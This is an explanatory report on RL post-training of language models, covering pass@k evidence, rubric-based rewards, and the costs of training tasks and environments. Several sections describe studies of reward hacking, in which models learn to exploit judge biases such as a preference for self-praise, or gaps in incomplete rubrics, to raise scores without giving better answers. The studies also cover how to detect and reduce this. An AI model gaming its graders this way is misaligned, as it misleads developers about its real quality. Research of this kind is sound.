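For V4, DeepSeek replaced the single RL stage on mixed tasks with the merged specialists described earlier. It also varied the length penalty between RL runs, which let users choose how much reasoning the model does (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Much of the other new work aimed to reduce the computation that automatic checking doesn't remove. During rollouts, V4 uses weights stored largely in 4-bit form, which saves memory and time. If another job interrupts a rollout, the system resumes it from a log of saved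 tokens. Restarting it from scratch would bias the model towards short answers, because those are more likely to finish before an interruption.

Automatic checks now need a lot of infrastructure. A model that edits files or runs programs must work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, and one DeepSeek cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these at once. Comparing a boxed number with the correct answer, as in R1-Zero's kind of task, cost almost nothing, so those savings don't fully carry over to tasks that need sandboxes.

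### Does RL add ability or only reliability?

If RL only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do, its low price is easier to understand, because the model learned most of what it needs in earlier training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is largely what happens. They measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows which problems a model can solve at all.

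An invented example shows how RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. A base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 across the two problems has risen from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A, so average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

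Yue and colleagues looked for this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each RL-trained model with its version before RL. They tested both versions on mathematics, code and problems with images, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1 in every comparison, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They also tried six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found little difference between them. All six left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

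Lucky guesses could produce the same curves, since a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it was credited with solving, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the RL-trained model for four of six. This suggests guessing doesn't explain the result, though the samples are tiny. The AIME figures also show that checking only final answers can reward unsound reasoning, at least on problems a model rarely solves.

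The study's main weakness is scale. Most of the mathematics models had trained on GSM8K and MATH, which are fairly easy, and one of the coding models had trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. They leave open whether much larger runs would outperform the base model there. R1-Zero's run was much larger, but its published AIME results are for single attempts and majority votes, which don't show what V3-Base would have solved in several hundred attempts.

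*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a more recent reply, argues that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if training follows a curriculum, usually moving from easier problems to harder ones. There is good reason to expect this to help, because practice on related, easier problems may raise the success rate on a hard one enough to give GRPO successful attempts to reinforce. Yue and colleagues' models had little chance to build up skills this way.

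There is strong evidence that RL mostly adds reliability in short runs on small models, but whether this holds for long runs on large models is an open question. DeepSeek's account of R1 is closer to Yue and colleagues' view than its talk of "self-evolution" suggests. DeepSeek explains in the supplement that V3-Base had seen a large amount of written reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions, so RL could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

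Reliability is still valuable, because a patient gets one diagnosis, and without an answer key nobody can tell which of 256 answers is right. But if RL adds little else, it can't make up for a base model that lacks the necessary medical or legal knowledge. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

### Where the checks stop

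A program can check only parts of most professional work. It can add up the columns in a financial report, but it can't judge whether the author has picked out the risks that matter to the reader. It can confirm that a contract names both parties and that the dates agree, but it may take a dispute years later, if there ever is one, to show whether an indemnity clause protects the client. Plans are also hard to check because people usually carry out only one, so the results of the alternatives stay unknown.

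Medical exams test only part of diagnosis, although their answer keys make it look more promising for automatic checking. At most about 1,600 of R1's 22,000 science questions were about health and medicine, and each listed the right answer among its options. A doctor has to decide which possibilities to consider and which tests to order, sometimes for an illness that no one ever identifies.

Rewarding only the parts of a task that a program can check encourages reward hacking. DeepSeek faced this problem with R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example of a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran RL for only hundreds of steps. By V4, it used rules and test cases only where verification was easy, and scored the rest with a model guided by rubrics.

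## How can a model be trained where there is no answer key?

Developers can train a model on open-ended work by splitting one hard judgement into several easier ones. They write a rubric for each prompt, have a language model check every answer against each criterion, and use the combined marks as the reward for RL. Rubrics come from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Teachers use them for much the same reason, since two people who disagree about an essay's overall quality may still agree on whether it cites its sources. The main weakness is that a model can learn to score well without giving better answers if the judge makes mistakes or the rubric is incomplete.

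### Scoring an answer against a rubric

First, an expert or a model writes criteria for one prompt and gives each a weight. During training, a judge model, meaning a language model that acts as the grader, reads each rollout and gives every criterion a mark of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A program then combines the marks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted sum divided by the total weight:

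r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight and c is its mark. The division keeps rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. A task with an answer key is a special case with only one criterion, "the answer matches the key".

Some criteria describe mistakes, and these get negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the formula so that an answer earns a penalty's points by avoiding the mistake:

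r = [sum of w × c over positive weights + sum of |w| × (1 − c) over negative weights] / sum of all |w|

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The model's answer warns her that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests paracetamol instead. It also tells her to skip tonight's warfarin and doesn't mention which symptoms need urgent care. The table shows how the answer scores on a rubric invented for this example.

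| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | +3 | 1 | 3 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the patient to change her warfarin dose without asking a doctor | −4 | 1 | 0 |

The answer earns 8 of 14 points, so r = 0.57. Without the advice to skip a dose, it would earn 12 points, or 0.86. An empty answer would get 0.29, because it avoids the penalty.

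Partial scores can let a model learn from a group in which every attempt fails. If four attempts earn 4, 8, 8 and 12 points, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the model learns to prefer the last attempt to the first. None of the four is perfect, so a grader that accepted only perfect attempts would have scored them all 0, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

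The developer can also combine marks more loosely, by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This avoids having to choose exact weights, but makes it harder to see why an answer scored badly.

### How much do rubrics help?

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested both ways of combining marks on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. Expert rubrics were scarce, so they had OpenAI models write an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt from reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. The model made 16 attempts at each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

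They compared rubrics with two simpler rewards. In the first, the judge gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. In the second, the judge could also see the reference answer. The best rubric method, in which the judge used the rubric to give one overall score, beat the first reward by a relative margin of up to 31% on the medical test HealthBench and up to 7% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. It beat the second by only a small margin.

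A further experiment shows where the benefit came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, overall score from the judge | 23.9% |
| RL, overall score, judge sees reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, human-written rubric | 34.8% |
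| RL, model-written rubric based on reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A model that had the reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as human-written ones. When it had to write them without the answer, they did barely better than an overall score from a judge that had seen it. Much of the gain therefore comes from having a good answer to compare against.

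GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench test, so a model could have done well on the test just by learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its questions are multiple-choice, and the gain there was much smaller.

### Training on experts' criteria

The largest 2026 experiment discussed here that used expert-written rubrics comes from Surge AI, which sells such data and so has an interest in the result. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. The share of criteria it met on held-out prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, to within half a point of a model about 60 times larger that had not received this training. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of following instructions,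 although these use rubrics too. More than half the training prompts involved business writing or scheduling, so the study provides little evidence about medicine or law.

Surge AI reports a similar result for a model that carries out tasks as well as writing text. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support company. After one pass through the training tasks, the model met every criterion on 36.8% of held-out tasks, up from 25.4%.

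Researchers at the investment company Vanguard tried to use far less expert time. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the query's meaning, naming the important entities, being specific and being well formed. They used the same rubric for every query. The final reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of search quality.

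With this reward, the correct answer appeared in the top three passages for 74.0% of questions, compared with 68.0% after training with a pass-or-fail reward. Most of that gap arose because pass-or-fail training gave worse results than searching with the original question, which scored 71.9%. Using the automatic measure alone also gave 71.9%, so the rubric added about two points.

The study also shows why graded scores help GRPO. Rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups under pass-or-fail scoring, but within about 44% when the rubric was included. The automatic measure alone reached 41% without improving the top-three result, so different scores are useful only if they favour better answers. Although the study has its origins in finance, Bansal and colleagues used general-knowledge questions with known answers, which the automatic part of the reward relied on. Their experiment shows that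 a little expert judgement can improve a reward, but it doesn't test training without an answer key.

### When the judge misreads a criterion

Reward hacking is harder to prevent with a judge model than with a checking program. In an ordinary test, a judge that sometimes accepts bad answers only makes the score slightly inaccurate. In training, RL reinforces those answers, so the model produces more of whatever misled the judge, and occasional mistakes can become regular ones.

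Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training models with one judge and checking its marks with a stronger panel. They used about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

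| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel on the original model's answers, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel on the original model's answers, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New marks rejected by panel, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| New marks rejected by panel, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The increases are better evidence of hacking than the levels, because a judge that makes random mistakes will also give some undeserved new marks. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. HealthBench scores followed the panel's, peaking at 29.3% after 200 steps and then falling to 27.7%, while the model trained with the strong judge reached about 32%. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

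Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The examples here return to the warfarin question.

- **Partial answers (36.0%).** A criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts only some of them. For example, it asks for a warning and an alternative painkiller, but the answer gives just the warning.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge credits something the answer only implies. The answer says "avoid ibuprofen", and the judge assumes that it has explained the risk of bleeding.
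- **Loose matches (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related statement in place of the required one, such as "painkillers can have side effects" instead of a warning about bleeding.

The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. The more recent *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar problem called "vacuous credit", where judges give high marks even when the required information or action is missing altogether.

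The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored 80, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the judge's remaining "errors" may therefore be reasonable disagreements, although requiring all three panel members to reject a mark should exclude many of these.

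A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that a flaw in a judge can cause reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges a bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the reward kept climbing while the score without the bias levelled off or fell. Training with an unaltered judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, while training with a judge biased towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1%. Because the researchers chose the size of the bias, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges are this flawed.

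### When the rubric leaves out something important

Even a perfect judge can reward a bad answer if the rubric is incomplete. Suppose the model corrects its advice about warfarin and lists the urgent symptoms, but recommends a dangerously high dose of paracetamol. The answer meets all three positive criteria and avoids the penalty, so it gets full marks because no criterion covers the paracetamol dose. A better judge can correct misreadings of the criteria, but this problem requires someone to add the missing criterion to the rubric.

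Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this problem in the medical model trained with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel's models picked the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they picked the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. They were also 2.8 times as long.

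The content of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to criteria that check whether a claim is true or something undesirable is absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. Removing the criteria about common mistakes from their model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged, perhaps because the models were bad at predicting which mistakes would occur.

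A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

These results may exaggerate the problem. The models that judged without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to mark down long lists that contained errors, which may have favoured the original model's shorter answers. No human experts made these overall comparisons, and each configuration had only one training run. Even so, the results cast doubt on gains measured only with rubrics. The model trained with the strong judge did improve on HealthBench, but about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's criteria rewards answers for including something.

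### Making rubric rewards harder to exploit

One approach is to use a judge model only for criteria that a program can't check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images. If a criterion has a checkable value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge model scores the remaining criteria, giving no credit, half credit or full credit.

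Yu and colleagues also set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, so that minor successes cannot offset a serious failure. If the warfarin rubric treated leaving the dose unchanged as essential, the answer in the table would score 0 instead of 0.57.

They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of image questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Its average score rose from 73.5 to between 76.4 and 77.4 with ordinary verifiable rewards, depending on the training set, and to between 77.7 and 78.2 with the new method. The gains are modest and most of the questions have known answers, so the results are better evidence for adding criteria to an answer key than for training without one.

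The method also made the grader slightly harder to fool. On answers the researchers designed to trick it, the grader wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the checking programs. Even for criteria with a checkable value, the rate was 21.4%. A program can compare two numbers correctly and still pass a bad answer if the language model extracts the wrong number.

None of this fixes an incomplete rubric. Yu and colleagues rely on large models to write their criteria and acknowledge that rubric quality can limit the results. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes the simpler approach of ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit any one of them. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best in its medical and science experiments.

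Developers can also stop training before hacking does much harm. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising, the model has probably learned what it can from the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

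### Which expert costs remain?

Rubrics greatly reduce the cost of grading, because an expert can write the criteria once and a model can apply them to every attempt. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on each of five passes through the prompts, so they used each rubric to score about 80 answers. At the invented price of $50 per answer used earlier, having doctors grade those answers would have cost $4,000 per prompt. Judge models can be much cheaper. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on judging for a small run of 50 training steps. Stronger judges cost more, however, and the results above show the risk of using cheap ones.

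Experts still have to decide what a good answer contains. For *LexRubric* (2026), a set of open-ended legal tasks, each expert earned $44 to $74 per task for work on the reference answer and rubric. Models can do part of this work, but how much depends on the field and the material they have. Rubrics generated by *FinAutoRubric* (2026) matched 81% of experts' criteria on one set of financial tasks but only 41% on another, though the experts' rubrics in the second set included many facts that the questions hadn't asked for. In medicine, *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a benchmark that found a persistent quality gap between experts' rubrics and models'. The HealthBench experiment suggests that models can close much of this gap if they have a good reference answer, which an expert may also have to supply.

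Checking the rubric takes further work. At Surge AI, a second expert reviewed each rubric, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Rubric authors also tested every criterion by grading an answer by hand and checking that the judge gave the same mark. They then edited the answer so that the correct mark changed, and checked that the judge's mark changed too. In one case, the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as breaking a rule against alliteration, and the author had to rewrite the criterion.

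With a rubric, a judge can score a treatment plan immediately, without the long wait for real-world results. But the score reflects what experts expect to work, not whether the patient recovered. A rubric can also bring further expense after it is written. As training changes a model's answers, new kinds of mistakes can appear that the original criteria don't cover, and someone who knows the field well has to notice them.

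## Where do training tasks come from, and what do they cost?

Developers get training tasks from outside vendors, their own staff, records of real work and, increasingly, models. Buying a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, much of it for experts' time. Models can now write tasks with little human help, but mainly ones whose answers a program can check.

### From commission to retirement

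A developer that wants its model to get better at spreadsheets can commission a copy of Excel from a specialist vendor to use as a training environment. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that sell environments.

The vendor's engineers first build the application, with a layer that turns the model's commands, such as a click or typed text, into actions in the software and returns the result. They then fill it with material, such as a year of invented sales records. The next step is to write the tasks. In one example from Barber and Denain, the model has to make a pivot table (a summary built from raw records) that shows revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a reference solution. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

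In specialised fields, experts supply much of the material. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, described a training environment for legal work in a talk published by Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on and outlined the emails and files it would involve. Models helped write the documents, and Mercor loaded them into copies of Google's office programs. One task asks for an oil tanker company's maximum liability, and the answer is scored against a rubric.

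Vendors then test the tasks on a model. Mercor has the model attempt each task ten times, scores the attempts, and uses automated checks and human reviewers to decide whether the scores are fair. In the pivot table task, a reviewer might find that the grader fails a correct table because the regions are in a different order, or passes one in which the model typed in the totals by hand. Barber and Denain's interviewees called resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of quality.

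The trials also show how hard a task is. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so the vendor can have a second person try to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee preferred a mix of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest become learnable as the model improves.

Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may retire the task. The model could still learn from it, since even a group of eight attempts has a 94% chance of including a failure. But a harder task is probably a better use of the same computation. The spreadsheet program stays useful because experts can write new tasks for it. Kourabi and Patel report that developers also save the logs of old attempts and use them in mid-training.

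### What buyers pay

Most public prices for training tasks come from a few people in the industry. Barber and Denain's interviews, published in January 2026, consisted of nine calls and nine written replies.

| Item | Reported price | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | one interviewee |
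| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | several interviewees |
| One task from Mercor | $50–10,000 | Foody |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | two founders of vendors |

The tasks can easily cost more than the application. Suppose a vendor charges $300,000 for the spreadsheet program and $1,000 for each of 600 tasks. The order costs $900,000, or $1,500 per task, and the tasks make up two-thirds of the total. If the vendor supplied a simple $20,000 copy of the program instead, the average cost per task would be $1,033.

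Task prices depend heavily on how long the expert works. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that a task taking ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500, before it adds a margin. Its tasks take an expert anywhere from a few hours to a month. Exclusive rights cost more because the vendor gives up sales to other customers. If five developers would each pay $1,000 for a task, the vendor must charge one of them $5,000 for exclusive rights to earn as much.

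Quality control limits supply more than a shortage of experts does. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is difficult. A researcher wondered how to make sure contractors weren't handing the work to a language model. Another complained that many vendors use AI to hastily build buggy website copies that are useless for training.

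Contractors' working conditions may make this worse. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. The project also tripled its workforce and withheld pay for tasks that ran over the time limit. This is one anonymous account, but such terms give experts a reason to hurry.

### How much computation does one task use?

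A flawed task also wastes the computation used to attempt it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should therefore pay more for each task. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL tasks, so it would benefit if developers agreed.

They put a typical attempt at 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Because attempts had been growing about fivefold a year, they projected 500,000 tokens a year later. They priced these at $15 per million, the public price of output from xAI's Grok 4 at the time:

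500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the task's life

At $7.50, an attempt would cost nearly 200 times as much as one of R1-Zero's. The table shows how sensitive the estimate is to its assumptions.

| Assumptions changed | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
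| 16 attempts | $120 | $600 |
| $3 per million tokens | $96 | $480 |
| All three of these | $4.80 | $24 |
| 1,000,000 tokens per attempt and 128 attempts | $1,920 | $9,600 |

Erdil and colleagues say the group size of 64 comes from DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero used only 16. The $2,400 estimate also uses a public price, which includes the seller's margin, so it measures the cost of training only if the developer could otherwise have sold the same computing time to customers. But the estimate leaves out the cost of updating the model. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time in RL post-training. If cost is proportional to time, adding the rest would raise the estimate to at most about $3,400.

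Foody said Mercor trained the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computation, or about $278 per task. That is a little over half of Mechanize's estimate for one run, though the comparison is rough. He also said the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, but Mercor sells training tasks and is reporting a result on its own kind of task.

High computing costs make it worth paying to avoid bad tasks, though developers needn't spend as much on writing each task as they do on computation. Suppose better checking cuts the share of unusable tasks from 20% to 5%. This saves an average of $360 per task if each task uses $2,400 of computation, but only $72 if each uses $480. Careful checking therefore saves the most on long tasks that the developer will use repeatedly.

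Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models and rely less on automatically generated tasks. The price prediction looks roughly right for some buyers, since Foody gave $2,000 as an example of what they pay. DeepSeek, however, has moved towards automatically generated tasks.

### Does human data cost more than computation?

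Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as training computation in 2024. Barber and Denain compare different costs and conclude that computation costs far more than environments. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026.

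| | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Revenue of major labelling companies | Final training runs of leading models released in 2024 |
| Barber and Denain | Environment spending that Anthropic discussed | OpenAI's projected research and development |

Zhu and Kang's measure of computation leaves out the experiments that precede a final run and the cost of building data centres. Their measure of data is broad, because a labelling company's revenue covers work for many customers and purposes. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote Bloomberg's figure of about $870 million for Scale AI's 2024 revenue, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

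Barber and Denain's comparison mixes two companies, and Anthropic may not have spent the $1 billion it discussed. The comparison also omits what developers pay their own staff to build tasks. Still, figures for Anthropic alone support the same conclusion. The company spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that spending goes to serving customers. But $1 billion of environments would exceed the cost of research computing in 2025 only if research took less than 14% of the $7.3 billion.

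Computation almost certainly costs more than data across a large laboratory's whole research programme, but for one extra training run on an existing model, the data may well cost more. At $2,000 each, Mercor's 1,800 tasks would have cost $3.6 million, seven times the cost of computation. At $200 each, they would have cost $360,000, less than the computation.

The same uncertainty affects Zhu and Kang's main case study. MiniMax-M1, an open reasoning model, used about 140,000 RL samples and $500,000 of computation. Zhu and Kang assume each sample would cost $100 for a person to label, which makes the data 28 times as expensive as the computation. At $3.57 per sample, the two costs would be equal. A new legal task would cost far more than $3.57, but a mathematics problem copied from an existing collection might cost less.

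### Tasks written by models

DeepSeek used models to build 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks for V3.2. Those tasks made up about 5% of the 85,000 used to train the model as an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out work. The rest used real tools, such as web search or a coding environment.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how an agent built each environment. Given a subject such as travel planning, the agent collected data from the web, stored it in a database and wrote tools for searching it. It then wrote a simple task, a program that solved the task with those tools, and another that checked the solution. If the check failed, the agent corrected one of the programs. Once the solution passed, the agent made the task harder and updated both programs.

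In one example, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants. The second day's spending limits depend on the price of that day's hotel. A model has to search through many combinations to find a valid plan, but a program can quickly check whether a plan follows the rules.

This helps answer a common objection to generated tasks. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that a model can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes and might get half of them wrong. Mercor has an interest in this argument because it sells human expertise, but the argument is reasonable for legal memos or slide decks. It is weaker for tasks like the trip, where a model can write rules that are easy to check and hard to satisfy. On 50 of the generated tasks, the DeepSeek model that had helped build them succeeded only 12% of the time, while three leading closed models scored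 between 34% and 62%.

DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of passing this filter. The filter removes impossible tasks, but it can favour tasks with lax checking programs, because those programs accept wrong answers as correct.

Training on these tasks carried over to other work. RL on the generated tasks alone improved V3.2's SFT version on three outside tests of tool use, while RL on search and coding alone did not.

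By September 2026, DeepSeek was also training its model to write better tasks, using difficulty and correctness as rewards. For coding, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a chain of agents. One designs the task, another builds the environment, and several others attempt the task. Another agent then looks for errors and loopholes, a repair agent fixes them, and the task is checked again. DeepSeek re-examines tasks when it uses them in new runs, because new attempts can expose further flaws.

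DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm for this model and attributes essentially all the post-training gains to better data and environments. This is the company's own assessment, and it concedes that the model is still far from perfect at creating tasks.

Some open projects now work at a similar scale. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments with databases and used them for RL. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generated 6,800 environments and nearly 80,000 tasks, and training on them improved models' use of some real software too. Large developers publish less. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the reports on several leading models describe synthetic data as central to agent training but don't release the data or explain in detail how the developers made it. Outsiders therefore can't work out what a usable generated task costs.

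### Tasks taken from real work

Public code is the easiest record of real work to turn into tasks, because past fixes often come with tests. According to Kourabi and Patel, the SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). It kept a change only if at least one test failed before it, those tests passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number. Kourabi and Patel also believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups for their private code.

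Training tasks can also come from records of product use. DeepSeek's employees and partners use its latest model in their ordinary work and can choose to send back logs and feedback. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes building mock versions of the tools that appear in this data, then recreating situations in which the model failed to use as training tasks. The coding company Cursor can also build tasks from its users' data, and Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Confidentiality makes these sources less helpful in medicine and law.

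Some answers in laboratory science also require a physical experiment. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, compared with Mechanize's estimate of $480 for computation. Developers can use simulations to rule out weak ideas first, but the training then depends on how accurate the simulations are.

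### The market in late 2026

Demand for expert-made tasks was still growing in late 2026. Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from foundation-model developers, according to a financial document reported by The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so human labour remains its main cost. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

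Vendors' claims about volume need more caution. Foody said certain large laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At his example price of $2,000 per task, one such customer would spend $100 million a month, or about 60% of Mercor's reported revenue for June. If several laboratories bought that many tasks, most must have cost much less than $2,000.

Vendors are also automating their own work. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports Foody's claim that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries. Those salaries presumably don't include its payments to contractors. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reports that in July Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment builder that Foody had personally backed. Mercor had earlier lost its business with Meta because of a security breach. Even so, investors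 valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice its valuation a year before, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

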